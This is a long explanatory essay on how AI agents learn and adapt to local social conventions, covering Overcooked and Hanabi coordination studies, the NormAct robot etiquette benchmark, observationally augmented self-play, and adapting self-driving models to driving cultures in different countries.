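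Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners largely because they met situations they had not seen in training. The researchers paired ten of these agents with each other, saved every tenth moment of the games, and then let each agent continue training with copies of itself from those moments. No agent trained with a different partner, so the agents had no chance to agree on shared conventions. Their scores with unfamiliar partners still rose sharply in the three layouts where ordinary self-play had done badly.

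| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Many of the famous failures in *Overcooked* were closer to a lack of skill than to a clash of conventions. For example, an agent that had never seen a plate left on the wrong counter stopped working. The largest remaining gap is in the ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks have to agree on which direction to move around the ring.

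*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues suggested. Its agents trained by self-play alone, but across many environments, and then cooperated well with people and with other leading agents, including in environments they had never seen. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is of little use when every kitchen is different, so the agents had to learn something more general. This is good evidence against the claim that self-play can never produce a good partner.

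Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which familiarity would not be enough. In some, only one cook can see the current recipe and has to communicate it to the other, who does the cooking. Self-play produces a code, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that doesn't work with agents from other training runs. In the hardest kitchens, no fixed code can work with a stranger, so the cooks have to establish one as they play, using the signal that appears after a correct delivery. The following scores come from the simpler of these two kitchens, where wrong deliveries lose points.

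| Method | With own training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, writing a program | 174 | 172 |

The last row comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models the rules of the game and asked each to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. Each model had up to two hours to test and revise its program, using only games between copies of it. The finished program then played without further help from the model. The programs signalled which convention they would use, detected when a partner departed from it and tried to establish a new one. A more capable general-purpose model was enough for this kind of kitchen, which Gessler and colleagues had expected to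 require fundamentally new methods.

It is unclear how independent these partners were. All six runs used the same language model, and even different models learn from much of the same text, so they may default to the same signals. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by different models also worked together, including in two newly designed kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six original layouts, yet its programs did better in cross-play than every earlier method, so it hadn't just memorised solutions. But two programs can default to the same signals without memorisation, and those signals may not be obvious to a given group of people.

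### Can an agent be robust enough?

Results like these suggest an objection to learning local conventions. If an agent can work with any partner, it may not need to learn what people do in a particular place.

The objection holds when one action works reasonably well with everyone, as the 0.9 lever does among strangers, because a robust agent can choose that action. A cook who can use either pot doesn't need to know which one the local staff prefer. But Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training with a mixture of partners does not help when conventions are incompatible, meaning that one player's part in the first convention and the other player's part in the second do not form an equilibrium. In the left-right game, the simplest example, an agent trained with equal numbers of left-keepers and right-keepers has only an even chance of picking the right side if it must commit before seeing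 anyone. It therefore does best to stay parked if it can, and adding more partners in the same proportions doesn't change this. Other-play leads to the same result because it swaps left and right at random.

Training with an uneven mix of partners doesn't help an agent follow local conventions. If more than five-sixths of its training partners keep left, the agent will drive on the left everywhere and score −5 for every encounter in a country where people keep right. More training improves its reactions in a crash but gives it no information about which country it is in.

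The agent could watch a few cars first, or start slowly and see what the others do, but it would still be learning the local convention, only faster. Strouse and colleagues' agent has a memory and can adjust to its partner in this way, as can the programs that negotiate a code in the kitchen. This works only if the other party reveals the convention before a mistake does serious harm. Cooks who make the wrong soup lose a few points and learn something useful, but two cars on a bend may crash on the first attempt.

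Hanabi provides a test of the objection. Many human players follow a published set of conventions from a group called H-Group, and a bot called Will-Hanabi can play by the beginner's version. Chirra and colleagues paired it with agents from several training methods. One method, a form of self-play with extra randomness, is extremely robust by the usual measure, as its agents average 24.43 out of 25 when paired with agents from other runs. With Will-Hanabi they average 4.41, because the way they learned to play with each other doesn't suit this partner.

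Claude Fable 5.1's programs were weaker in cross-play, the usual measure, where they scored 19.50, but they scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi. When the researchers also gave the model a description of the beginner's conventions, that score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the description raised the score from 7.42 to 18.54. But with bots trained on recorded human games, which were not set up to follow these conventions, the description changed each model's score by less than 1.5 points, and two of the four models scored lower with it.

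The researchers then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for making the same moves as a program that knew the conventions. This kept the cross-play score at about 24 and raised the score with Will-Hanabi to nearly 22. Training can therefore combine skill with local knowledge, but here that knowledge came from a written description. A few observations of local behaviour can guide self-play in much the same way where no description exists.

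Fable scored 14.87 without the description, far above any conventional self-play agent. The models scored between 83% and 89% when Chirra and colleagues tested them on the beginner's conventions. Fable's training data probably included accounts of how people play Hanabi, and it may have used some of that information without being prompted to.

### Etiquette from general data

A household robot that plans with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, may have the same advantage. It has never lived in a house, but its training data contain a vast amount about how people behave in them. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether such models put this knowledge to use. They built 550 simulated scenes, seen from the robot's point of view, in which the robot can do an ordinary task either politely or rudely. The instructions don't mention the relevant norm.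 The scenes cover five kinds of norm, divided into eleven types of task:

- **Public rules:** crossing a road at the crossing, and waiting in a queue.
- **Etiquette and interaction:** not interrupting a conversation, giving way, and approaching people before talking to them.
- **Resource responsibility:** turning off taps, putting shared objects back, and washing used dishes.
- **Privacy and ownership:** staying out of private rooms, and leaving other people's belongings alone.
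- **Social relationships:** letting an elderly person rest first.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. They hardly ever followed some norms. For example, when asked to eat some bread, the models usually did, but none washed the dish afterwards.

The models complied much more often when given a hint. A general reminder, such as "please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. In the task about private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. Compliance alone can overstate how well a model performs, because a robot that does nothing also stays out of private rooms. Even with the specific rule, the models both followed the norm and reached the goal in only 50.6% of trials.

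Zhao and colleagues tried more kinds of hint with Gemini 3 Pro, to find out what it was missing.

| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a large collection | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
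| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The scene description raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule did, although it only described what was there, such as a marked crossing between the robot and its destination, and did not state a rule or recommend an action. Gemini had evidently already learned that people should use crossings, but it needed prompting to apply that knowledge to the scene. This also explains why looking up norms in a collection of more than 150,000 entries hardly helped, since a model that has already learned a rule gains little from being given it again. A better search might still help more, because the researchers did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant.

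*NormAct* therefore measures whether a model recalls familiar etiquette at the right moment, a useful ability that these models often lacked. Newer models may well score higher, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can discover a local rule, because Zhao and colleagues chose widely known norms in advance. They warn that these norms are not culturally universal. A model would still get full marks for washing its dish in a house where guests are supposed to leave the washing-up to the host. To test for discovery, researchers need rules that the model cannot have read about, which is why some invent arbitrary ones.

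Etiquette the robot already knows can even cause mistakes. In the queuing task, the robot has to join the end of a visible line. Suppose it then works at a clinic where patients ask who arrived last, remember that person's face and sit wherever they like. The robot finds no line and goes straight to the desk, ahead of everyone waiting.

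## Choosing the right convention from a few observations

The robot at the clinic would have done better to watch for ten minutes first. It would have seen each new patient ask a question, look at whoever answered and sit down. If it can already ask questions and wait its turn, it only has to learn which way of queuing this clinic uses.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built a training method on this idea. They assume that the group has already settled on an equilibrium, so each member's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. The newcomer can then ignore most of the ways people could behave and only has to work out which equilibrium fits what it has seen. A few observations may be enough for it to choose between driving on the left and driving on the right. They could not teach it the rest of the task, such as steering and avoiding collisions, so it learns that by practising in simulation.

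### How much a newcomer can learn from two cars

Suppose a newcomer to the left-right game initially considers the two conventions equally likely, and knows that 95% of drivers follow the local one, whichever it is. A car on the left is 19 times as likely in a place where people keep left (95%) as in a place where they keep right (5%). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, each car seen on the left multiplies the odds that the local convention is to keep left by 19, and each car seen on the right divides them by 19.

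| Cars seen | Odds of "left" | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One on the left | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Two on the left | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |
| Two on the left, one on the right | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The newcomer also has to allow for drivers who ignore the convention. After it sees one car on the left, the chance that the next driver keeps left is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. That is above the five-sixths that a cautious newcomer needs before setting off, and driving on the left now has an expected payoff of 0.43. A second car on the left raises the payoff to 0.69. More cars cannot raise it above 0.7, because one driver in twenty ignores the convention.

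The calculation treats each car as separate evidence, but three cars that swing right around the same parked lorry are closer to one observation than to three. The result also depends on how strictly people keep to the convention. If only 60% did, each car would multiply the odds by just 1.5, and the newcomer would need to see 15 more cars on the left than on the right to be as confident as it was after two. The equilibrium assumption makes strict adherence more plausible, since drivers who lose 5 in every crash have a strong reason not to stay on the wrong side.

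### Observationally augmented self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, needs a simulator of the task, including the rewards, and a set of observations, *D*, from the group that the newcomer will join. Each observation pairs a state with the action a group member took in it. For example, a member whose goal was to the east, with another agent just ahead, stepped north.

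Ideally, the newcomer would solve this problem:

maximise Σ log π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*), summed over every agent *i* and every observation (*s*, *a*) of that agent,

on condition that each π*ᵢ* is a best response to the other agents' policies.

Here π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that agent *i* takes action *a* in state *s* under its policy. The sum of the logarithms is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the policies make the observed actions more probable. The condition allows only equilibria. In the left-right game, the newcomer could check both conventions against the data, but a game with many states has far too many possible policies to check each one.

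The method therefore lets self-play look for an equilibrium and uses the data to influence which one it finds. Each agent tries to increase

expected reward + λ × log-likelihood of the observed actions

where λ sets how much the observations count. (The printed formula adds the log-likelihood to a loss, which training is supposed to reduce. Taken literally, that would push agents away from the observed behaviour, but the rest of the paper makes the intention clear.) Training then goes as follows.

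1. Give every simulated agent a random policy.
2. Let the agents play together, and estimate how each policy should change to earn more reward.
3. Take a batch of observations, and work out how each policy should change to make those actions more likely.
4. Change each policy by the first amount plus λ times the second, and repeat from step 2 until the policies settle.
5. Put one of the trained agents into the real group.

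The left-right game shows how the two parts interact. Suppose both simulated drivers keep left with probability *q*, and the newcomer has seen *n* cars, all on the left. As a driver raises its own probability of keeping left, its reward changes at a rate of 12*q* − 6, which is positive only when *q* is above ½. Plain self-play therefore ends on the left if it starts above ½ and on the right if it starts below. The observations add λ*n*/*q* to this rate, which always favours the left. With λ*n* = ½, the tipping point falls from 0.5 to about 0.39, and once λ*n* exceeds ¾, every starting point leads to the left.

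With the weaker setting, drivers who start below 0.39 don't fully settle on the right either. They end up keeping left about 11% of the time, because the pull of the data balances that of the reward. This compromise is not an equilibrium of the real game, and it would cause a crash in nearly one encounter in five.

Lerer and Peysakhovich give a different example of the same problem. Five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally the equilibria are all A and all B, but if the data force one agent to keep choosing A, the other four can settle on B. To prevent this, the researchers suggest reducing λ towards zero during training, so that only the true rewards matter at the end. In the left-right example, though, reducing λ would remove the compromise by moving those drivers fully to the right, which is an equilibrium but the wrong one.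 To avoid that, the data need enough weight early in training to get the agents past the tipping point. In the paper's experiments, λ stayed at 1 throughout, apparently without harm.

### Basins of attraction

Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved that observations can help, though for a simpler procedure called best-response dynamics. Two players take turns, and each switches to the best reply to the other's current policy. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this process reaches it. To use the observations, the researchers start with a random policy, replace its action in every observed state with the action the group took there, and then run the process as usual.

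According to the theorem, under a certain condition, overwriting never removes a starting policy from the basin of the group's convention. There is always at least one observation that adds a new starting policy to the basin. So the data can raise but never lower the chance that the players reach the right convention.

The condition, called Markov strategic complements, is roughly that you have more reason to follow a convention the more closely your partner follows it. More exactly, one policy is closer to a convention than another if, in every state, it either matches the other policy or does what the convention requires. The condition holds if moving one player's policy closer to a convention always moves the other player's best reply closer to it or leaves that reply unchanged. The theorem also assumes that best-response dynamics always converge.

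The first step of the proof starts with a policy that already leads to the convention. Replacing some of its actions with the convention's moves it closer, and by the condition every later reply is at least as close as it would have been. Since the original process reaches the convention, the new one must too. The second step starts with a policy that does not lead to the convention and corrects its actions one state at a time. Correcting every action produces the convention itself, so at some point a single correction must turn the policy into one that leads to the convention. Observing the convention's action in that state supplies this correction.

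The condition can fail when a half-learned convention is worse than none. Suppose that on a narrow bridge, drivers coming downhill roll up to a line and stop there while uphill drivers cross. If a newcomer coming downhill waits well back from the line, uphill drivers can cross as usual. But if the newcomer has learned to roll up to the line and not to stop at it, uphill drivers should hang back. The newcomer's behavior is now closer to the local convention, but the uphill drivers' best response is further from it.

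The theorem concerns only how training starts. Changing a neural network's action in one state also affects its actions in others, so the practical method keeps applying the data during training. Some evidence suggests that this continuing influence matters more than the starting point. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) studied small games of pure conflict that each have a whole range of equally good equilibria. The training method keeps a policy close to a reference policy, which Leal chose to aim for one particular equilibrium. The trained policies differed from the requested probabilities by an average of 0.007, and the result depended on the reference rather than the initial policy. When Leal kept the reference fixed at a policy that was not an equilibrium, it still steered the outcome, but an opponent could exploit the resulting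 policies. This resembles the compromise that a constant λ can produce.

### Traffic, a code and a stag hunt

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method on three tasks. The first was their traffic game, with ten agents. They had to phase in the penalty for collisions over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right.

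The researchers then trained new agents with observations from one of these groups and placed each new agent among nine of that group's members. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to guide a new agent to the side the group used. It earned nearly as much reward as an agent that had trained with the group from the start. Twenty is more than the two cars in the earlier example, but many observations, such as those of an agent standing still, give little information about which side to use. Behavioural cloning from the same observations produced a poor driver.

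In the second task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and a listener has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols. If each landmark gets a different symbol, there are 6,840 possible codes (20 × 19 × 18), so two pairs that trained separately would hardly ever adopt the same one.

Cloning worked well for a new speaker, which only has to learn three symbols. It failed badly for a new listener, even with hundreds of observations, because the listener must also learn to reach a landmark from wherever it is. Observationally augmented self-play needed relatively few observations for either role, since the listener could use the rewards to learn to navigate.

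The third task is a version of the stag hunt, a standard game about whether to risk relying on a partner. Two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. Early in training, when the partner moves more or less at random, chasing the stag rarely earns points. Ordinary self-play agents therefore learned to gather plants, and they did not learn to hunt together in any training run.

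To create a group of hunters, the researchers temporarily made plants worthless and gave a small reward for reaching the stag alone. They then trained newcomers under the original rewards, using observations of the hunters. With a moderate amount of data, the newcomers often learned to hunt, a better equilibrium that self-play never found by itself, and they scored higher than two ordinary agents that had trained together. This works only if the group has already found the better equilibrium, because a newcomer that observed plant-gatherers would learn to gather plants.

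| Task | What the newcomer had to find out | Cloning alone | Self-play with observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Which side to keep to | Failed | Worked with 20 observations |
| Speaker | Which symbol stands for each landmark | Worked | Worked |
| Listener | What each symbol means | Failed | Worked with relatively few |
| Stag hunt | Whether the partner hunts | Failed | Often worked with a moderate number |

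Cloning succeeded only when the task consisted entirely of following the convention. In the other cases, the newcomer also needed a skill that it could not learn from so few observations.

### Learning from actions alone

A simulator can easily record each action together with what the agent could see, but on a real street, a newcomer may see a van move over without knowing what its driver saw or where the van was going. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) describes a French driver arriving in England, who notices that everybody stays on the left and does not need to know what each driver was responding to.

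Their method therefore adds unpaired data, meaning a collection of the group's actions without the states that led to them. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish the group's actions from the newcomer's. The newcomer trains to fool it, which encourages it to use the same actions as the group in the same proportions. Its training reduces a sum of three losses:

loss = self-play loss + λ₀ × loss on paired data + λ₁ × loss on unpaired data

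Tucker and colleagues calculate how much a newcomer can learn from the proportion of the time a group uses each action. Suppose there are 12 equally common situations and three possible actions. A policy assigns one action to each situation, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies. If the newcomer knows that the group uses each action a third of the time, only 34,650 remain. If the group uses one action in ten of the situations and each of the others once, 132 remain. If it always uses the same action, only one remains. The French driver is in this last position when choosing a side of the road, because English drivers keep left in almost every situation.

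In less extreme cases, the newcomer still needs some paired observations. In one experiment, networks compressed pictures of handwritten digits into short codes and then reconstructed the pictures. The convention to learn was which codes stand for which digits. Without paired examples, a new network arranged its codes in much the same clusters as the old one but attached them to the wrong digits, an error that eight paired examples corrected.

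In another experiment, a speaker directed a partner to a target. The new agents had 4,096 unpaired messages to learn from. With two, three or four paired examples, they did significantly better than agents trained by cloning or by Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, but with none or one they could not work out which message belonged to which state. A third experiment, in which three agents had to pull levers in the right order, gave similar results. In each experiment, at some point, the method matched the others while using half as much paired data. Unpaired data can therefore replace some paired observations, but usually not all.

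The unpaired sample also has to be representative. A newcomer that had only watched a queue at a red light might learn that local drivers never move. Tucker and colleagues saw a milder form of this in early tests, when too little data pushed agents towards a narrow set of actions. They dealt with it by collecting more unpaired data and giving the discriminator less weight. A warning sign of the problem is that the newcomer passes the discriminator while its reward in self-play falls.

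### What has to be true of the group

In all these experiments the "existing group" consisted of other trained networks. People differ from them in several ways that matter to the argument.

People do not always play an equilibrium. Suppose drivers in a village still brake for a level crossing that closed years ago. Braking there wastes time, so it is not a best response, and self-play will train it away as λ decreases. The newcomer will then have practised only with simulated drivers who don't brake there, and may follow a real driver too closely.

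The designer also has to get the rewards right, because they determine which conventions are equilibria. If the stag-hunt simulator had wrongly valued each plant at 6 points, gathering plants could have earned more points than hunting, even with a willing partner. Observing hunters would then have pushed the newcomer towards hunting, even though the rest of its training favoured gathering. An unrealistic simulator causes similar trouble, because the newcomer would learn to drive in conditions that don't exist on real roads.

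Lerer and Peysakhovich deliberately left conflicts of interest out of their games. Nobody gains by departing from the convention, and everyone in a group is equally happy with it. But two drivers who reach a narrow gap together may each prefer the equilibrium in which the other waits, so knowing the local custom may not settle who goes first.

### A harder test with human games

The group in the traffic game differed from the alternative in one main respect, but human groups usually have many conventions at once. The card game Hanabi gives a better idea of how much data it takes to learn them. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games from an online community that follows the H-Group conventions. They used all of them to build bots that play like the community's members, and released 1,858 games for other researchers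 to train agents on. Each agent then plays 1,000 games with the bots.

| Training method | Human games used | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Self-play, kept close to a cloned player | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Training with a cloned player as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |

The third method closely resembles observationally augmented self-play. It starts from a cloned player and penalises the agent for straying from that player's choices. It scored only slightly higher than plain self-play, although the 1,858 games contain about 120,000 moves, thousands of times as much data as the traffic experiment needed. The best method, off-belief learning, used no human games. It begins with agents that take each hint literally, then adds interpretation one level at a time. Dizdarević and colleagues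 conclude that existing methods could not make good use of a small set of human games.

The result limits how much an agent can learn from a few observations, though it does not refute the equilibrium-selection argument. H-Group players learn many techniques and mix them within a game, so two observations may identify one technique but leave dozens uncertain. More data helped a great deal. An agent trained with a player cloned from the full dataset averaged 22.59.

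Dizdarević and colleagues also tested whether players cloned from human data still need a penalty for straying from human play. They continued training cloned players by self-play without the penalty. In the three-player game, a cloned player had averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two of the human-like bots. After the extra training, these scores fell to 3.99 and 6.93. The agent had lost the conventions it started with and had not yet found good ones of its own, which supports keeping the penalty during training.

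Some conventions are also too rare to appear in a small sample. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often each play in Hanabi would fail if players took hints only literally, and compared this with the actual failure rate. The difference measures how much players gain from reading more into a hint. It was 26 percentage points for people from the same online community and about 22 for the most advanced off-belief agents. Much of the human advantage came from hints that point to a card other than the ones they directly describe. After a colour hint of this kind, the difference was 61 points for people and 14 for those agents.

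Such plays make up about 4% of the human total, so a random sample of 20 plays would contain fewer than one on average. The off-belief agents had not seen any human games, so their failure doesn't rule out learning this convention from observation. The stag hunt suggests that this might work, since the newcomers there learned a convention that self-play never found, but the agents would need to see the convention in use.

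A written description can cover rare cases that a sample misses. Chirra and colleagues trained a network to imitate programs that knew the H-Group conventions, using almost the same combined objective as Lerer and Peysakhovich, with λ at 0.2. But a program can supply the conventional action in any state the network reaches, whereas recordings cover only the states that people reached. When playing with two of the bots based on human games, the best of these networks averaged 21.75, compared with 19.70 for the strongest off-belief agents in the same tests.

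A one-sentence instruction can help an agent choose a convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes agents trained with a plain-language instruction, such as to play the cards whose colour a partner has just named. The instruction steers the agents toward one of several policies that may be equally good in self-play, and people coordinated with the agents much better when they knew the instruction.

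### Tests with people

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested agents with people rather than with bots based on recorded games. They recruited 56 Hanabi players of varied ability to play with unfamiliar partners. Their main agent trained with a model of human play and stayed close to human choices, then looked ahead during the game to avoid serious mistakes. It averaged 17.18 points with these players, while human experts who joined them as strangers averaged 14.54. A simpler agent, trained only to play well with an imitation of a human player, scored 16.73, which was not significantly different from the main agent's score.

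The ranking changed among the 14 players who described themselves as experts. When paired with these players, human experts averaged 23.14 and the new agent averaged 19.29. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts do well together because their community has converged on a few well-known sets of conventions. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the idea that sharing a convention matters more than being good with partners in general.

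These agents learned from roughly 240,000 human games, so the study does not show that a few observations are enough with real people. Hu and colleagues also raise a problem with observationally augmented self-play. When the data come from many players of different skill, there may be no single equilibrium that describes them all. In the traffic game, this would be like observing learners, taxi drivers and tourists without recording who was who.

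### When the group knows more than one convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich's newcomer always adapts to the group, even if the group could do better. In a kitchen where the cooks know two ways of dividing the work but usually choose the slower one, it would learn the slower one. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents for partners who may know several conventions. They do this in three stages:

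1. Train many agents by self-play, and group them into conventions according to which agents score well together.
2. Train flexible partners, each of which can adapt to some of the conventions but not all.
3. Train the final agent with a mixture of fixed and flexible partners, without telling it which is which.

The final agent learns to try a better convention first and to adopt its partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow. In simulated tests where some conventions gave higher rewards than others, it scored 10–50% higher than earlier methods with flexible partners and up to 5% lower with fixed ones. Sriraman and colleagues attributed the lower scores to the time the agent spent trying better conventions. In a 20-round matching game with a partner fixed on the worst convention, their agent kept trying for three to six rounds before switching to the partner's convention, while most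 of the other agents switched within three.

All of these partners were simulated too, and a failed attempt in the matching game lost only the points for that round. A kitchen robot could probably try offering a cook the plates from the other side a few times without serious consequences, but a car cannot safely test whether oncoming drivers are flexible by driving on the other side of the road.

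## Driving in a new country: what transfers and what must be relearned

A self-driving car taken to another country can already steer, brake and keep its distance, and its software can look up the local traffic law. It still has to learn how people there behave, which can differ a great deal even where laws are similar.

### Crossing on red in Strasbourg and Nagoya

For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé, Bellut and colleagues filmed pedestrians at three sites in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. All seven sites had traffic lights, a speed limit of 50 km/h and enough foot traffic for ten or more people to cross together. They filmed on working days and excluded tourists. Pedestrians crossed against a red light in 41.9% of 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 2.1% of 1,631 in Nagoya.

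A car that had learned about pedestrians only in Nagoya would expect nearly everyone facing a red light to stay on the kerb, and in Strasbourg it would often be wrong. Many people in Strasbourg presumably cross on red when the road is clear, so the 42% figure is not the chance that someone waiting will step in front of a car. The car needs to predict when people will cross on red, whether or not a robot on the pavement should do the same.

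A car told only that it was in Strasbourg or Nagoya could soon infer which from how pedestrians cross. Each crossing on red multiplies the odds of Strasbourg by about 20, and six crossings in a row on green multiply the odds of Nagoya by about 23. But Pelé and colleagues found that people were strongly influenced by others at the crossing, so a group that steps out together provides little more evidence than one person. When crossing on red, Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as French ones to be influenced in this way. So the car also has to learn how much one person stepping out raises the chance that others will follow.

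The study covers one city in each country, and Strasbourg may not be typical of France. But the cities differ by nearly 40 percentage points, while men (40.6%) and women (25.7%) in the same study differ by 15.

### One driver, different weights

Drivers differ between places too. A company could train a new model on recordings of local drivers, but many places have few such recordings. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning most of the driving in a country with plenty of data and then adjusting a few numbers for the new country.

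They divide driving into an "archetype", which they assume drivers everywhere share, and a "driving culture", the informal habits that local drivers have in common beyond what the law requires. In the formulas below, *s* is the situation on the road and *a* is an action, such as accelerating or moving sideways. Φ(*s*, *a*) is a list of twelve numbers that describe the immediate result of the action, and *w* is a list of twelve weights, one for each number. The reward for a single step is

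*R*(*s*, *a*) = Φ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Drivers also care about what happens next, so the method adds up the expected results over time:

Ψ(*s*, *a*) = expected value of Φ(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γΦ(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²Φ(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Here *s*₀ and *a*₀ are the current situation and action. Lu and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a result ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of an action to a driver with weights *w* is then

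*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Ψ, the archetype, represents the consequences of each action, and *w*, the culture, represents the weights that local drivers give those consequences. As a simplified example, suppose that only progress and closeness to other vehicles matter. Overtaking a lorry brings 8 units of progress and 5 of closeness, while staying behind it brings 5 and 2. If local drivers give progress a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of −0.5, overtaking is worth 5.5 and staying behind is worth 4, so they overtake. In a country where progress has the same weight but closeness has a weight of −2, overtaking is worth −2 and staying behind is worth 1, so drivers stay behind. Ψ is the same in both places, and only *w* differs.

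In the actual method, a neural network estimates Ψ, and its twelve outputs need not correspond to anything as easy to name as progress. The network receives the car's speed, its acceleration, and the time to collision in eight directions, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speeds. The method moves from Germany to China as follows.

1. Set all twelve weights to 1, and train the network on the full set of German recordings.
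2. Freeze the network, so that Ψ can no longer change.
3. Take a small sample of Chinese recordings, and adjust the weights in small steps until the model's accelerations are as close as possible to those of the Chinese drivers.

Much of this resembles behavioural cloning, although it is called "inverse reinforcement learning", because the network learns to reproduce recorded accelerations. The last step sets only twelve weights, so a small sample can be enough. A whole network fitted to the same sample would probably learn the quirks of the few drivers in it.

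However, freezing Ψ can leave the model with wrong predictions in a new country. Ψ includes what is likely to happen after an action, which depends partly on how other drivers respond. If German drivers make room for a merging car and drivers elsewhere close the gap, the same merge leads to different results. New weights change how much each result matters, but the model still predicts the German results.

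### What the highway tests found

Lu and colleagues used three public sets of highway recordings, covering 44,475 km of driving in Germany, 6,541 km in China and 5,068 km in the United States. In the main tests, they trained on the German set, then refitted the weights with 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. If those percentages refer to distance, that is about 87 km in China and 111 km in the United States.

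They compared the refitted model with the unchanged German model and with a network trained from scratch on local recordings. The table gives the typical error in time to collision, in seconds, over randomly chosen cases. A lower error means the model kept clear of other vehicles much as local drivers did.

| Model | Local data used | Error in China | Error in the USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 | 5.3 |
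| German model, weights refitted | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (USA) | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Separate network, trained locally | 30% | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Separate network, trained locally | 80% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The refitted model did best in both countries. It also changed lanes about as often as local drivers did, in 32% of trajectories in China and 29% in the United States. The separate network came equally close when it had all the local data, but with only 5% of that data it changed lanes in 53% and 56% of trajectories. The paper's headline result, a 98.67% reduction in the need for local data, is 100% minus 1.33%. That figure excludes the German recordings, which cover nearly seven times the distance of the whole Chinese set, though excluding them is reasonable for a company that already has them.

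### Culture or congestion

The first two rows of the table are the most useful to compare because they use the same network. Refitting the weights reduced the error by about two-thirds in China and by more than nine-tenths in the United States. A small local sample therefore made the model's spacing more like that of the recorded drivers, though it is less clear that this had much to do with culture.

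Cars in the German set mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (about 34 to 101 mph), while those in the Chinese and American sets mostly stayed below 25 (56 mph). When Lu and colleagues sorted drivers into three equal groups by speed and acceleration, even the most aggressive group averaged only 34 mph in China and 29 mph in the United States, which on a highway suggests heavy congestion. The paper that introduced the Chinese recordings is about driving systems for traffic jams. A German driver in a jam would also go slowly and leave shorter gaps.

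The recordings also differ in age, with the American ones dating from 2005 and the papers introducing the German and Chinese sets from 2018 and 2023. They may differ in quality too. Average acceleration was 1.1 to 1.4 metres per second squared in the three American groups and 0.2 to 0.39 in the Chinese ones. The Americans may have driven more jerkily, but researchers have long known that this American dataset contains noisy accelerations, and the refitted weights could reflect that noise.

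Some results suggest there was little to relearn. The unchanged German model was already within 0.3 metres per second of the average speed of every Chinese group, and refitting hardly changed these averages. The model's design helps explain the close match. It receives the car's current speed and outputs only a change to it, so a car already moving slowly in a Chinese traffic jam will keep moving slowly. For acceleration in the United States, the unchanged model had a slightly lower error than the refitted one, 0.4 against 0.46.

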